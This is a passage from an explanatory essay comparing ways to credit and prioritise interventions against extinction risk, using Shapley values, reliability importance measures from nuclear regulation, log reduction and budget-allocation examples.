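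If the government were split into ten agencies with $6 million each, and the vaccinations needed all ten, the extra 500,000 vaccinations would have eleven necessary contributors instead of two. The charity's share would fall to an eleventh.

| | One government | Ten agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Government's total share | 3.25 million | about 3.45 million |
| Charity's share | 250,000 | about 45,000 |
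| Government's cost per vaccination credited | $18.46 | about $17 |
| Charity's cost per vaccination credited | $0.40 | $2.20 |

The charity still looks more cost-effective, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of 46 to a factor of 8. Sempere notes a related problem with comparisons between fields. If a $5,000 donation saves a life only with three other necessary contributors, the donor gets credit for a quarter of a life and would have to give $20,000 to get credit for a whole one. With a hundred necessary contributors in all, the same credit would take $500,000. Two charities' figures may therefore differ mostly because one of them listed more partners.

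With partial blocks, a team can lose credit by describing itself as several teams. If intervention A needed two separate teams, their combined Shapley value would be 0.1125 points, less than the 0.133 that A gets as a single team. A would reduce the risk only once the later of the two teams joined, and by then B and C would be more likely to have removed some of it.

One reply is the *Owen value*, which Owen introduced in 1977 for games whose players already belong to groups. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group join one after another. Each group then gets the Shapley value it would have as a single player, and its members divide that amount. If the two halves of the divided stage form one group, each gets a sixth, so the stage again gets a third in total. If the ten agencies form one group, the charity is again credited with 250,000 vaccinations.

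However, someone has to choose the groups for the Owen value. If five agencies belong to the central government and five to the state, and each set counts as a group, the charity becomes one of three necessary parties and gets credit for about 167,000 vaccinations. For a catastrophe, it's natural to group interventions by the stage they act on. This works well for projects that help at only one stage, but a project that helps at two has no obvious group.

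### The answer depends on the order of events

The Shapley formula gives every order the same weight, although the stages of a real catastrophe usually happen in a particular sequence. Reliability engineers have studied cases where some orders are more likely than others. In 1975 Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan proposed measuring a component's importance by the probability that its failure is the one that makes the system fail. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) shows that these probabilities add up to 1.

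If the components' lifetimes are independent and identically distributed, every order of failure is equally likely, and the Barlow-Proschan index equals the Shapley value. *On the Extensions of Barlow-Proschan Importance Index and System Signature* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) gives the example of three components in series, where the first failure stops the system and each component has an index of one third. Each component also has an index of one third when the three are redundant and the system stops only after all of them fail.

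Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip had explored the connection between reliability measures and game-theoretic values three decades earlier, in a report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They wrote that apparently nobody had noticed it, even though the game theory was up to two decades older. They proved that the index has Shapley's formula when components fail symmetrically and nobody repairs them.

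Repairs can make a component's share of the system failures it causes differ from its Shapley value, even if all the components are alike. In one example, a system fails when component 3 and at least one of components 1 and 2 are down. The Shapley values are 2/3 for component 3 and 1/6 for each of the others. If components are rarely down, component 3 causes about half of the system's failures and the others cause about a quarter each. If components are down nearly all the time, component 3 causes almost every failure. The shares match the Shapley values only if each component is down two thirds of the time.

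The index also helps explain why dividing a stage changes its credit. Szajowski and Średnicka give Barlow and Proschan's result that the importance of a module, a group of components that works as a unit, is the sum of its components' importances. Grouping components therefore doesn't change their total importance as long as their actual lifetimes stay the same. The divided stage's share jumps from a third to a half because all orders are assumed equally likely first for three stages and then for four. If one stage consists of two events that must both happen, and all four events have lifetimes with the same distribution, that stage is more likely than the others to finish last, so the orders of the original three stages can't also be equally likely.

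In a strict sequence, the last stage always completes the catastrophe. A virus, for example, must escape before it can spread, and spread before it can reach the last refuge. The Barlow-Proschan index then gives the final stage a value of 1 and the earlier stages 0. The index identifies the event that completed the extinction but doesn't measure whether the release was necessary. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip point out that such a measure gives no weight to a component that always fails before the system does.

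A fixed sequence also brings back the asymmetry between causing and preventing, because the average no longer includes each order's reverse. The last stage gets all the responsibility for a catastrophe, while the first successful block gets all the credit for averting one. In the running example, A, B and C get 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 points when they join in that order. For the existing defences, fixing the sequence reverses the ranking. Prevention gets 0.50 of the 0.99 averted, response 0.30 and resilience 0.19, although resilience had the largest Shapley value.

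Variants of the Shapley value cover the cases between assuming one fixed order and treating all orders as equally likely. Relaxing Shapley's assumptions produces whole families of related values, according to an introduction to the essay collection *The Shapley Value* (1988). One variant averages only over the orders that a constraint permits. Another weights each order by its probability, as Marichal and Mathonet do for components with unequal or dependent lifetimes. In both variants, the shares still add up to the total because they do so in every order.

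If A must join before B but C can join at any time, three of the six orders remain, and the averages are 0.167 for A, 0.133 for B and 0.400 for C. This reverses the ordinary Shapley ranking, which puts B ahead of A. If A, B and C were instead three necessary stages under the same constraint, A could never come last, so its share would be zero, while B would get two thirds and C one third. These variants give up symmetry, since two equally necessary stages can get different shares depending on their positions.

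Whether to constrain the order depends on what it represents. The stages of a pandemic happen in a natural sequence, but teams don't have to work on them in that sequence. People can stock refuges years before anyone improves laboratory security, and all the defences may be ready before a virus appears. In *Shapley values*, Sempere also argues against rewarding contributors for their position in the order. If two donors must each give $1,000 for a project to succeed, one can wait until the other has paid and then claim the whole benefit. Under the ordinary Shapley value, each gets half the credit, so waiting gains nothing.

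## How much does one intervention lower the total risk?

A funder deciding what to pay for next needs to know the marginal risk reduction. For a chain of stages, calculating it takes only one multiplication, whereas dividing credit requires averaging over many orderings.

In the three-layer model, the total risk is p = c × g × e. Suppose an intervention lowers c by an amount Δc and leaves g and e alone. The new total is (c − Δc) × g × e, so the risk falls by

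Δc × g × e.

An intervention at one stage lowers the total risk by the absolute cut at that stage times the probabilities of all the other stages. A's 10-point cut therefore lowers the total risk by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.002, or 0.20 percentage points, if it comes first (the first-in value), and by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.025 = 0.00075, or 0.075 points, if it comes last (the last-in value).

The same multiplication gives the effect of a one-percentage-point reduction at each stage. A point off c lowers the total risk by 0.02 points, a point off g by 0.025, and a point off e by 0.2. A point off the last stage therefore lowers the risk ten times as much as a point off the first, even though the first stage is the most likely to occur and might look like the best place to intervene. In a thousand futures, a point off c prevents ten catastrophes, but only one catastrophe in fifty ends in extinction, so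 this averts 0.2 extinctions on average. A point off e averts two extinctions among the 200 futures that have a global catastrophe.

If an intervention cuts c by a fraction r, the total risk becomes (1 − r) × c × g × e, which is (1 − r) × p. Cutting g or e by the same fraction has the same effect.

### Counting halvings

Halving any one of c, g and e halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose a rule that planners should ask which of the three they can halve the most times. If the same effort could halve e twice or c once, working on e would leave a quarter of the risk, while working on c would leave half.

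The rule is also their reason for avoiding stages that are close to certain. If a stage has a probability of 0.98, existing defences stop 2% of cases and would have to stop 51% to halve that probability. To halve a stage probability of 0.05, the defences only have to go from stopping 95% of cases to 97.5%.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that halving the probability of a near-certain stage "may be much harder". They are right to say "may", because the probability alone doesn't show how hard it is to reduce. A stage may be nearly certain because nothing could stop it, as when an asteroid's dust already covers the planet, or because nobody has tried to stop it, in which case the first efforts could achieve a lot. Likewise, a stage's probability may already be tiny because people have made all the easy improvements, which would make another halving difficult. Planners therefore have to estimate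 what is achievable at each stage.

Relative cuts can also be compared only within a single risk. Halving the probability of one stage of a 0.01% risk removes 0.005 percentage points, while a 5% cut at one stage of a 1% risk removes 0.05 points, ten times as much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not settle how to choose between risks, but they suggest giving each risk its own c, g and e and modelling how each probability changes with spending.

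### How reliability engineers measure importance

Engineers have a similar problem when they want to know which part of a machine matters most for safety. They often start with a *fault tree*, a diagram of how *basic events*, such as a pump failing, combine to cause a *top event*, such as damage to a reactor's core. In the running example, extinction is the top event, and the three stages are basic events that must all occur to cause it.

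Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events* defines several measures of how much one basic event matters. The main ones compare the actual risk, p, with two hypothetical risks. The first, p₊, is the total risk if the stage were certain to occur whenever the earlier stages had. The second, p₋, is the total risk if the stage could never occur.

- *Birnbaum importance* is the rate at which the total risk changes as the stage probability changes. It equals p₊ − p₋.
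- *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the probability that, if the top event has happened, at least one route to it that includes the basic event has occurred in full. A route here is a minimal cut set, meaning a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event, with none to spare.
- *Risk achievement worth* (RAW) is p₊ ÷ p, the factor by which the risk would grow if the stage became certain.
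- *Risk reduction worth* (RRW) is p ÷ p₋, the factor by which the risk would shrink if the stage became impossible.

The running example has only one minimal cut set, which contains all three stages. Its results are:

| | A catastrophe strikes | It becomes global | It causes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Total risk if the stage is certain (p₊) | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
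| Total risk if the stage is impossible (p₋) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk achievement worth | 2 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Risk reduction worth | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Fussell-Vesely importance is 1 for every stage because every extinction passes through every stage. Blocking any stage reduces the risk to zero, so risk reduction worth divides 0.01 by zero and is infinite. Haugen and Rausand define an *improvement potential*, p − p₋, which avoids the division but is 0.01 for all three stages. All three measures are numerical versions of the but-for test. Removing any necessary stage removes the whole risk, so no measure based on the effect of removing a stage can rank the necessary stages.

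Birnbaum importance does rank the stages. For a single chain, it is the product of the other stages' probabilities, which is the factor that multiplies an absolute cut in the formula for marginal risk reduction. But it doesn't depend on the stage's own probability, which Haugen and Rausand say some may regard as a weakness. If the last stage's probability, e, were 0.0001 instead of 0.05, its Birnbaum importance would still be 0.2, but blocking it completely would remove only 0.002 percentage points of risk. To estimate how much an intervention would lower the total risk, a planner has to multiply Birnbaum importance by an achievable cut in the stage's probability.

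Haugen and Rausand suggest also using Birnbaum importance to decide which estimates to refine. Finding good estimates for all the inputs is one of the slowest parts of a fault-tree analysis, so an analyst can begin with rough guesses and then spend most time on the events with the highest importance. In the running example, an error of one percentage point in e, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, shifts the total by 0.2 points. The same error in c, the chance that a catastrophe strikes, shifts it by 0.02 points. Better evidence about e would therefore improve the estimate far more than equally precise evidence about c.

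### What to improve and what to maintain

RAW also ranks the stages, but by how much the total risk would rise if the protection at each stage disappeared. If nothing kept a global catastrophe from killing everyone, the total risk would rise from 1% to 20%. If prevention disappeared, the risk would only double, to 2%, because prevention already fails half the time.

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, recommended using risk reduction worth to choose which features to improve and risk achievement worth to decide where to focus on maintenance and equipment reliability. In a chain of necessary stages, risk reduction worth is infinite for every stage, so only risk achievement worth is useful.

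Birnbaum importance combines both concerns. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip describe one measure for someone defending a system, the chance that repairing a component would restore the system, and another for a saboteur, the chance that breaking the component would bring the system down. If failures are independent, the two add up to Birnbaum importance. In the running example, the defender's measure is 0.01 for every stage, so the stages differ in Birnbaum importance only because the saboteur's measure differs, at 0.01, 0.015 and 0.19.

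This makes RAW a poor guide to where new work would help. *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows that an event's RAW can never exceed 1 divided by its probability. A necessary stage's RAW always equals that limit, so it gives no information beyond the stage's probability.

A stage's RAW can rise when someone improves its defences. In an example from Vrbanić and colleagues, a system relies on a single safety feature that fails 10% of the time, so the feature has a RAW of 10. Halving the feature's failure probability would halve the system's risk and double the feature's RAW to 20. Adding a backup that works half the time would also halve the risk, but the original feature's RAW would stay at 10. Vrbanić and colleagues regard the doubled RAW as a warning of over-reliance on one very dependable part.

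Intervention C also halves the total risk. It raises the last stage's RAW from 20 to 40 but leaves that stage's Birnbaum importance at 0.2. The higher RAW is a good reason to inspect the refuges regularly, but not to build more of them.

### Equal points or equal percentages

Ranking stages by importance requires an assumption about what work at each stage would achieve. According to Borgonovo (2006), *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, ranking by Birnbaum importance amounts to assuming that every probability changes by the same small number of percentage points, while ranking by Fussell-Vesely importance amounts to assuming that each changes by the same percentage, at least in the kind of model nuclear analysts use.

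If a year's work can cut the probability of any stage by one percentage point, it lowers the total risk most when spent on the last stage. If it can instead cut any stage's probability by a relative 10%, the total risk falls by the same amount whichever stage is chosen. Neither assumption fits A, B and C, whose cuts differ in both percentage points and relative size.

The two assumptions can produce very different rankings. Borgonovo compares them for 20 basic events from a published reactor model, using criticality, a measure that ranks events in the same order as Fussell-Vesely importance. The event ranked first under equal percentages is seventh under equal points, and the fifteenth moves up to first. The correlation between the two rankings, weighted toward the top of the list, is −0.32, so they tend to run in opposite directions. Borgonovo invented the events' probabilities because the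 original publication didn't report them, so the result shows only how far the rankings can diverge.

A planner who knows the actual cuts can use them instead of either assumption. Borgonovo's preferred tool, the *differential importance measure*, multiplies each event's Birnbaum importance by its actual change in probability and expresses the result as a share of the total for all events. For A, B and C's actual cuts, the shares are 21%, 26% and 53%.

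The shares always add up to 100%, and a group's share is the sum of its members' shares. This works because the measure is meant for changes so small that their overlaps are negligible. A, B and C make cuts too large for that, so the measure divides up 0.95 points, the sum of their first-in values, although together they remove only 0.70 points.

### How US nuclear regulation uses the measures

Engineers originally designed American nuclear plants to withstand a fixed list of accidents. Equipment needed for those accidents counted as "safety-related" and had to meet special requirements for quality assurance, testing and documentation. Later risk assessments found that some of this equipment matters little to safety and that some equipment outside the category matters a great deal. A 2004 rule, 10 CFR 50.69, lets plant operators adjust the requirements accordingly.

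The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005) explains how to sort the equipment. Risk here mainly means core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year of a reactor's operation. A component is a candidate for the "safety-significant" category if it exceeds any one of three thresholds:

- The Fussell-Vesely importances of its failure modes add up to more than 0.005.
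- The highest RAW among its own failure modes is above 2.
- The highest RAW among its common-cause failures, in which several components fail together for the same reason, is above 20.

In the guideline's example, a valve has six failure modes, some of which it shares with other valves. None has a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.004, but their combined importance is 0.01082, above the threshold. The valve's own highest RAW is 1.7, below the threshold. However, if this valve and two others all failed to open for a common reason, the risk would rise by a factor of 54. The valve therefore qualifies on two of the three tests.

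If the three stages of the running example were reactor parts, all of them would qualify, because each has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, which is 200 times the threshold. That is reasonable for a screening test, which is meant to identify the parts that deserve special care. Real plants also have many separate accident sequences, so most parts contribute to only some of them, and Fussell-Vesely importance can distinguish between parts.

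The guideline requires further checks before a component that stays below every threshold is treated as unimportant. Analysts must repeat the calculation under different assumptions, for example with every human-error probability raised to the top of its plausible range, and review the component's role in defence in depth. A panel of experienced staff makes the final check. Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues (2024) list other regulatory uses of importance measures, including in plants' technical specifications, maintenance and reactor oversight.

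### The safety advisers' objections

The measures drew criticism while regulators were still designing the rule. In *Proposed Plans for Developing Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that people who rely on the measures need to understand their limits, using a single chain as its main example.

Suppose a dangerous event starts once every 100 years at a reactor, and the reactor's only protection system fails one time in 100. Core damage then occurs once every 10,000 years on average. The protection system has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1 and a RAW of 100. If the plant adds several more protection systems, each able to prevent the damage on its own, the risk falls sharply and the plant relies much less on the original system. However, the original system's Fussell-Vesely importance is still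 1 and its RAW is still 100.

Suppose extinction in the running example also required a fourth stage with a probability of 0.1. The total risk would fall to 0.1%, but the RAWs of the first three stages would still be 2, 2.5 and 20. Their Birnbaum importances would fall to a tenth of what they were. That is correct for a planner, because cutting the probability of any of those stages by one percentage point would now lower the total risk by only a tenth as much.

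The Committee then gives the opposite case, in which the measures change but the protection system does not. It goes back to the plant with one protection system and adds a separate risk from external events such as earthquakes, ten times as large as the original risk. The protection system's Fussell-Vesely importance drops from 1 to 0.09 and its RAW from 100 to 10, but improving it would still prevent as many accidents per year as before.

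Errors elsewhere in the analysis can therefore distort a component's score. If analysts exaggerate the earthquake risk to be cautious, components unrelated to earthquakes look less important. The guideline partly addresses this by having operators assess fires, earthquakes and other hazards separately, and by repeating the calculation without a flooding risk that is dominant and probably overstated.

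Fixed thresholds have a similar problem. Two components at different plants can have the same importance score, yet the same change in their reliability prevents many more accidents at the plant that started out riskier. The Committee quotes specialists who thought a universal RAW threshold made little sense. It also doubts whether analysts who calculate RAW for hundreds of components properly account for how one failure changes the chances of others.

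In a second letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards added that the measures usually apply to one component at a time, although some decisions affect whole groups. A group of components can be important even if none of them is important individually. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, had already warned that there is no simple relationship between the importance of single components and that of a group.

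Adding Fussell-Vesely importance scores is correct for components that each provide a separate route to an accident, but not for events that must all occur. Suppose 20 components each provide a separate route, and each has an importance of 0.004. Each is below the threshold of 0.005, but Borgonovo's formula for alternative causes gives the group an importance of 0.08, the sum of the individual values. An operator who relaxed the requirements for all 20 because each looked unimportant would affect 8% of the risk. When the events must all occur, the group's importance is the same as each member's. The three stages of the running example each have an importance of 1, and the group also has an importance of 1, so adding the scores would count the same risk three times.

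The Committee preferred to calculate how much a decision would change the core damage frequency, which is marginal risk reduction applied to reactors. It accepted importance measures where that calculation is impractical, such as for a change in quality-assurance paperwork whose effect on failure rates nobody has measured. For a short chain with known cuts, the direct calculation is easy, so there is little reason to use importance measures instead.

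### Log reduction

Relative cuts don't add up any more than the absolute falls in risk do. A, B and C cut the risk by 20%, 25% and 50%, which sum to 95%, while all three together cut it by 70%. What multiplies correctly is the fraction of risk that each one leaves behind:

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. An intervention's *log reduction* is minus the natural logarithm of the fraction of risk that remains after it.

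| Intervention | Fraction of risk that remains | Log reduction | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
| All three | 0.3 | 1.204 | 1.74 |

The last column is the log reduction divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. It is the number of halvings in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' rule, extended to cuts other than half.

Each intervention's log reduction is the same in every order, so we can calculate the total without averaging over orders. Including the existing defences in the calculation raised A's Shapley value 43-fold, but A's log reduction is 0.223 with or without them, provided that A still cuts the probability of its stage by a fifth.

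Dividing the work between two teams doesn't change the total log reduction either. If one team lowers the first stage's probability from 0.5 to 0.45 and another lowers it from 0.45 to 0.4, their log reductions are 0.105 and 0.118, which add up to A's 0.223. The second team's log reduction is slightly larger for the same drop of five percentage points because it started from a lower probability.

A accounts for 18.5% of the total log reduction, B for 23.9% and C for 57.6%. Each share is within about one percentage point of the intervention's share under the Shapley value, and the calculation is much shorter.

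The amount of risk an intervention removes depends on both its log reduction and the starting risk. C has a log reduction of 0.693, so it halves the risk, removing 0.5 percentage points from a risk of 1% but only 0.15 points from a risk of 0.3%. Blocking a stage completely gives an infinite log reduction. If two teams each do this, log reductions can't be used to divide the credit between them, but the Shapley value gives each team half.

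Log reductions also add up only along a single chain. In the Committee's example with earthquakes, the protection system's route contributes 0.0001 to the yearly risk and external events contribute 0.001. Halving the protection system's failure probability gives a log reduction of 0.693 on its own route, but only 0.047 on the plant's total risk. Halving the risk from external events gives a log reduction of 0.606 on the total. Doing both halves the total, which is a log reduction of 0.693, more than the 0.653 sum of the separate reductions. The absolute reductions, 0.00005 and 0.0005 per year, do add up here because the two improvements never prevent the same accident.

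## When do the three rules rank interventions differently?

A's value ranges from 0.075 to 0.20 percentage points depending on the rule and the baseline, and the values of B and C vary too. But every rule so far ranks C first, B second and A third. Naive counterfactual impact, the Shapley value and marginal risk reduction always give the same order when interventions act independently on one chain and all cost the same.

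### Equal costs

Suppose the interventions already in place leave a fraction m of the original risk p. Another intervention now makes a relative cut of r at its own stage. It removes the same fraction r of whatever risk remains, so

added value = p × m × r.

With B in place, for example, m is 0.75. C would then add 1% × 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375 percentage points, and A would add 1% × 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.15 points.

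When two interventions could be added to the same set, p and m are the same for both, so the one with the larger relative cut reduces risk more. Relative cut therefore sets the order for both first-in values, where m is 1, and marginal risk reduction, where m depends on what is actually in place.

Comparing two interventions by last-in or Shapley value takes another step, because these values include cases where one of the two joins after the other. Both belong to a family of rules called *semivalues*. A semivalue averages what a contributor adds to each set it could join, giving equal weight to sets of equal size. The first-in value puts all the weight on the empty set. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) explains that putting all the weight on the set of everyone else gives the last-in value. The Shapley value spreads the weight evenly over the possible sizes.

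Bubboloni and Moretti (2026), in *Comparison games and ranking of players*, prove a formula for the gap between two contributors under any semivalue, though they say the result was already well known. The gap between i and j is a weighted sum of

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})

over every set T that contains neither of them. Here v is the risk a set removes, and no weight is negative. On a chain, this difference equals p × m × (rᵢ − rⱼ), where m is the fraction of risk that T leaves. If i makes the larger relative cut, no term is negative, so i can't rank below j.

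For C and A, the set T is either empty or contains only B, and the Shapley value gives each case a weight of one half. The gap is

(0.500 − 0.200)/2 + (0.625 − 0.400)/2 = 0.2625 points,

which is the difference between their Shapley values of 0.396 and 0.133, apart from rounding.

The rules can still differ over ties. The voting theory paper *Ordinal equivalence of power indices* (Freixas, 2011) calls a semivalue regular if it gives some weight to sets of every size. Semivalues that aren't regular may give two voters equal scores even though one is the better partner. Last-in value has this weakness. If C blocked its stage completely, A and B would both have a last-in value of zero, but the Shapley value would still rank B above A.

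Ranking by relative cut also finds the best set of projects when costs are equal. A funder who can afford any two of the three leaves the least remaining risk by choosing B and C, which have the largest relative cuts. So for a funder with equally priced projects on one chain, the choice of rule makes no practical difference. It still matters for dividing a prize, because the shares depend on the size of each number. Freixas makes a similar distinction in voting between power as a payoff, where the numbers are shares of something, and power as influence, where people mostly want a ranking.

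### Unequal costs

Now suppose that A costs $3 million, B $4.5 million and C $10 million. To compare what each million buys, the funder divides every value by the project's cost. The first three rows of results are in percentage points per million dollars, and the last is in log reduction per million dollars.

| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3m | $4.5m | $10m | |
| First-in value ÷ cost | 0.200/3 = 0.067 | 0.250/4.5 = 0.056 | 0.500/10 = 0.050 | A, B, C |
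| Last-in value ÷ cost | 0.075/3 = 0.025 | 0.100/4.5 = 0.022 | 0.300/10 = 0.030 | C, A, B |
| Shapley value ÷ cost | 0.133/3 = 0.044 | 0.171/4.5 = 0.038 | 0.396/10 = 0.040 | A, C, B |
| Log reduction ÷ cost | 0.223/3 = 0.074 | 0.288/4.5 = 0.064 | 0.693/10 = 0.069 | A, C, B |

C is the worst buy by first-in value and the best by last-in value. The rules always rank the projects in the same order by total value, but they never give the same ratios between those values. C costs 3.33 times as much as A, so it beats A per million spent only if its value is more than 3.33 times A's.

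| | C relative to A | C relative to B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3.33 | 2.22 | 1.50 |
| First-in value | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Shapley value | 2.97 | 2.32 | 1.28 |
| Log reduction | 3.11 | 2.41 | 1.29 |
| Last-in value | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.33 |

Last-in values exaggerate the difference between large and small projects because every project except the largest has to follow the largest. When A comes last, B and C have left only 37.5% of the original risk for it to reduce, compared with the 60% that A and B leave for C, the largest project.

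For any pair of independent interventions on a chain, the Shapley value and log reduction give ratios between the first-in ratio and the last-in ratio. The rules can therefore rank the pair differently only if the ratio of their costs falls in that range. The range is wide for C and A, from 2.5 to 4, but for two projects with relative cuts of 2% and 1%, it runs only from 2 to about 2.02. A funder comparing small projects will almost always get the same order from any of these rules.

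The Shapley value and log reduction can rank interventions differently. If C cost $9 million, it would rank first by log reduction per million dollars, but A would still rank first by a small margin by Shapley value per million dollars.

The Shapley ranking can also change with who is counted as a contributor, even if the projects' costs and effects stay the same. Counting the three existing defences as contributors raised A's Shapley value to 5.7 percentage points, and the same calculation gives 7.2 for B and 15.6 for C. Per million, that is 1.90 for A, 1.61 for B and 1.56 for C, so B overtakes C. The ranking by log reduction stays at A, C, B because an intervention's log reduction doesn't depend on who else is counted as a contributor.

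### Fixed budgets

A funder needs the set of projects that removes the most risk within its budget, not a ranking. With three projects, it can check every set.

With $10 million, the funder can afford either C, which removes 0.50 points, or A and B together, which remove 0.40, so C is better. With $13 million, the funder can afford both A and C, which together remove 0.60.

The next table compares the best set of projects at each of five budgets with the set the funder would get by going down each ranking and funding every project that still fits.

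| Budget | Best set | By first-in (A, B, C) | By last-in (C, A, B) | By Shapley or log reduction (A, C, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.5m | B: 0.25 | A: 0.20 | A: 0.20 | A: 0.20 |
| $7.5m | A and B: 0.40 | A and B: 0.40 | A and B: 0.40 | A and B: 0.40 |
| $10m | C: 0.50 | A and B: 0.40 | C: 0.50 | A and B: 0.40 |
| $13m | A and C: 0.60 | A and B: 0.40 | A and C: 0.60 | A and C: 0.60 |
| $14.5m | B and C: 0.625 | A and B: 0.40 | A and C: 0.60 | A and C: 0.60 |

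The first-in ranking does badly once the budget reaches $10 million. Following it puts $7.5 million into A and B, which leaves too little for C. Recalculating after each purchase wouldn't help, because once A is in place, B would remove 0.044 points per million dollars and C 0.040, so B would still come next.

The last-in ranking does better, but it fails at budgets of $4.5 million and $14.5 million. In both cases it leads the funder to choose A because A is cheaper per unit of risk removed, even though the funder could afford B and has no other use for the money saved.

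Funding interventions in the order C, B, A gives the best set at every budget, even though this order ignores costs. C alone removes more risk than A and B together, so the best set includes C whenever the funder can afford it. B removes more risk than A, so it comes next if the remaining money covers it.

A weaker version of C breaks the pattern. Suppose it made a relative cut of only 30% and cost $7.5 million.

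- With $4.5 million, the best choice is B, so B has to come before A in the ranking.
- With $7.5 million, the best choice is A and B, which remove 0.40 points against C's 0.30, so C can't come first. B must therefore be first.
- With $10.5 million, the best choice is A and C, which remove 0.44 points. But a funder who starts with B has only $6 million left and can't afford C.

No fixed order picks the best set of projects at all three budgets, because a ranking compares projects one at a time and the best set also depends on how well their costs fit the budget.

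Computer scientists call this the *knapsack problem*, after a hiker choosing which items to pack under a weight limit. The risk version fits it exactly when benefits are measured in log reductions, because these add up across projects as the values of packed items do. A greedy method makes one choice at a time and never goes back. Queen's University's *Knapsack Problems* (2019) tells students that, in practical terms, nobody will ever find a greedy method that always gives the best set. *When the Greedy Solution Solves a Class of Knapsack Problems* gives conditions under which one such method succeeds, and examines how large its error can be when it doesn't.

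The difficulty is mostly theoretical for a short list of projects, because ten projects have 1,024 possible sets and a spreadsheet can calculate the remaining risk for each one.

### Divisible effort

Fixed budgets cause trouble because the funder must fund each project in full or not at all. Now suppose the funder can pay for any part of a project and returns are constant, meaning each million spent on it multiplies the stage probability by the same factor.

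Spending $3 million on A multiplies the first stage's probability by 0.8. If each million has the same proportional effect, it multiplies that probability by the cube root of 0.8, or about 0.928, which is a cut of 7.2%. On the same assumption, each million spent on C cuts the last stage's probability by 6.7%, and each million spent on B cuts the middle stage's by 6.2%.

These pieces each cost $1 million, so the equal-cost proof applies. First-in, last-in and Shapley values all rank them A, C, B, the same order as log reduction per million dollars. The earlier rankings differed only because they compared $3 million of one project with $10 million of another.

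With constant returns, the best plan is to put money into the project with the most log reduction per million until there is nothing left of it to buy, and then move to the next. If that weren't so, the funder could move a dollar from a project with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio and leave less risk. At $10 million the plan is to buy all of A and seven-tenths of C. The total log reduction is

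0.223 + 0.7 × 0.693 = 0.708,

which removes about 0.508 percentage points.

That figure is useful even when the projects are indivisible, because no affordable set of whole projects can beat it. C alone removes 0.50 points, so a funder with $10 million knows that a longer search could find a set that removes at most 0.008 points more.

### When to fund several layers

With constant returns, a funder who could buy as much of every project as it liked would put the whole budget into one stage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading money across prevention, response and resilience because they expect returns to diminish. Funders make the easiest improvements at each layer first, so after a while the next dollar does more at another layer. They add that defence in depth tends to be best "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total".

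To see where the condition comes from, let Lᵢ(x) be the log reduction from spending x on layer i. The funder wants to make the sum of these as large as possible. If one more dollar adds more log reduction at one layer than at another, it's worth moving a dollar there. At the best split, no such move is left, so

- the last dollar adds the same log reduction at every layer that gets money, and
- the first dollar would add no more than that at any layer that gets none.

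These returns are measured in log reduction, not in risk removed. Halving e, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, removes 0.5 percentage points from a 1% risk, and halving it again removes only 0.25. This drop is no reason to switch to another layer, because the first halving also made work on c and g half as valuable. There is reason to switch only when the next halving at one layer takes more resources than the last one did.

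In separate work on prioritising research, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" to describe how quickly returns diminish in fields with many different problems. Over a reasonable range, each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of progress. In one of his examples, the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has stayed roughly level while research spending has grown exponentially, though he says it's unclear how much of this is because the easy discoveries have already been made.

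Applying the law to a stage also requires assuming that each unit of progress multiplies the stage probability by the same factor. Each doubling of the total ever spent on a layer then cuts its stage probability by a fixed percentage. Suppose, generously, that each doubling halves it, and that society has spent $40 million on prevention, $20 million on response and $10 million on resilience.

Each layer's stage probability is then multiplied by its old total divided by its new one. The risk is lowest when the product of the three new totals is highest, which for a given sum happens when the totals are as equal as possible. So the first $10 million should all go to resilience, which brings it level with response. The next $40 million should be split equally between resilience and response, which brings both level with prevention. Spending on prevention is worthwhile only after that first $50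 million.

| New budget | Best split (prevention / response / resilience) | Risk left with best split | Risk left if all goes to resilience | Risk left with equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 0 / 0 / 10 | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| $30m | 0 / 10 / 20 | 22% | 25% | 27% |
| $80m | 10 / 30 / 40 | 6.4% | 11% | 7.0% |

An equal split of $10 million wastes most of the money on layers that are already expensive to improve. An equal split is nearly as good as the best split when the budget is $80 million, and putting everything into resilience is much worse. If the layers respond differently to money, the best total spending on each layer is proportional to the log reduction it gets from a doubling of spending.

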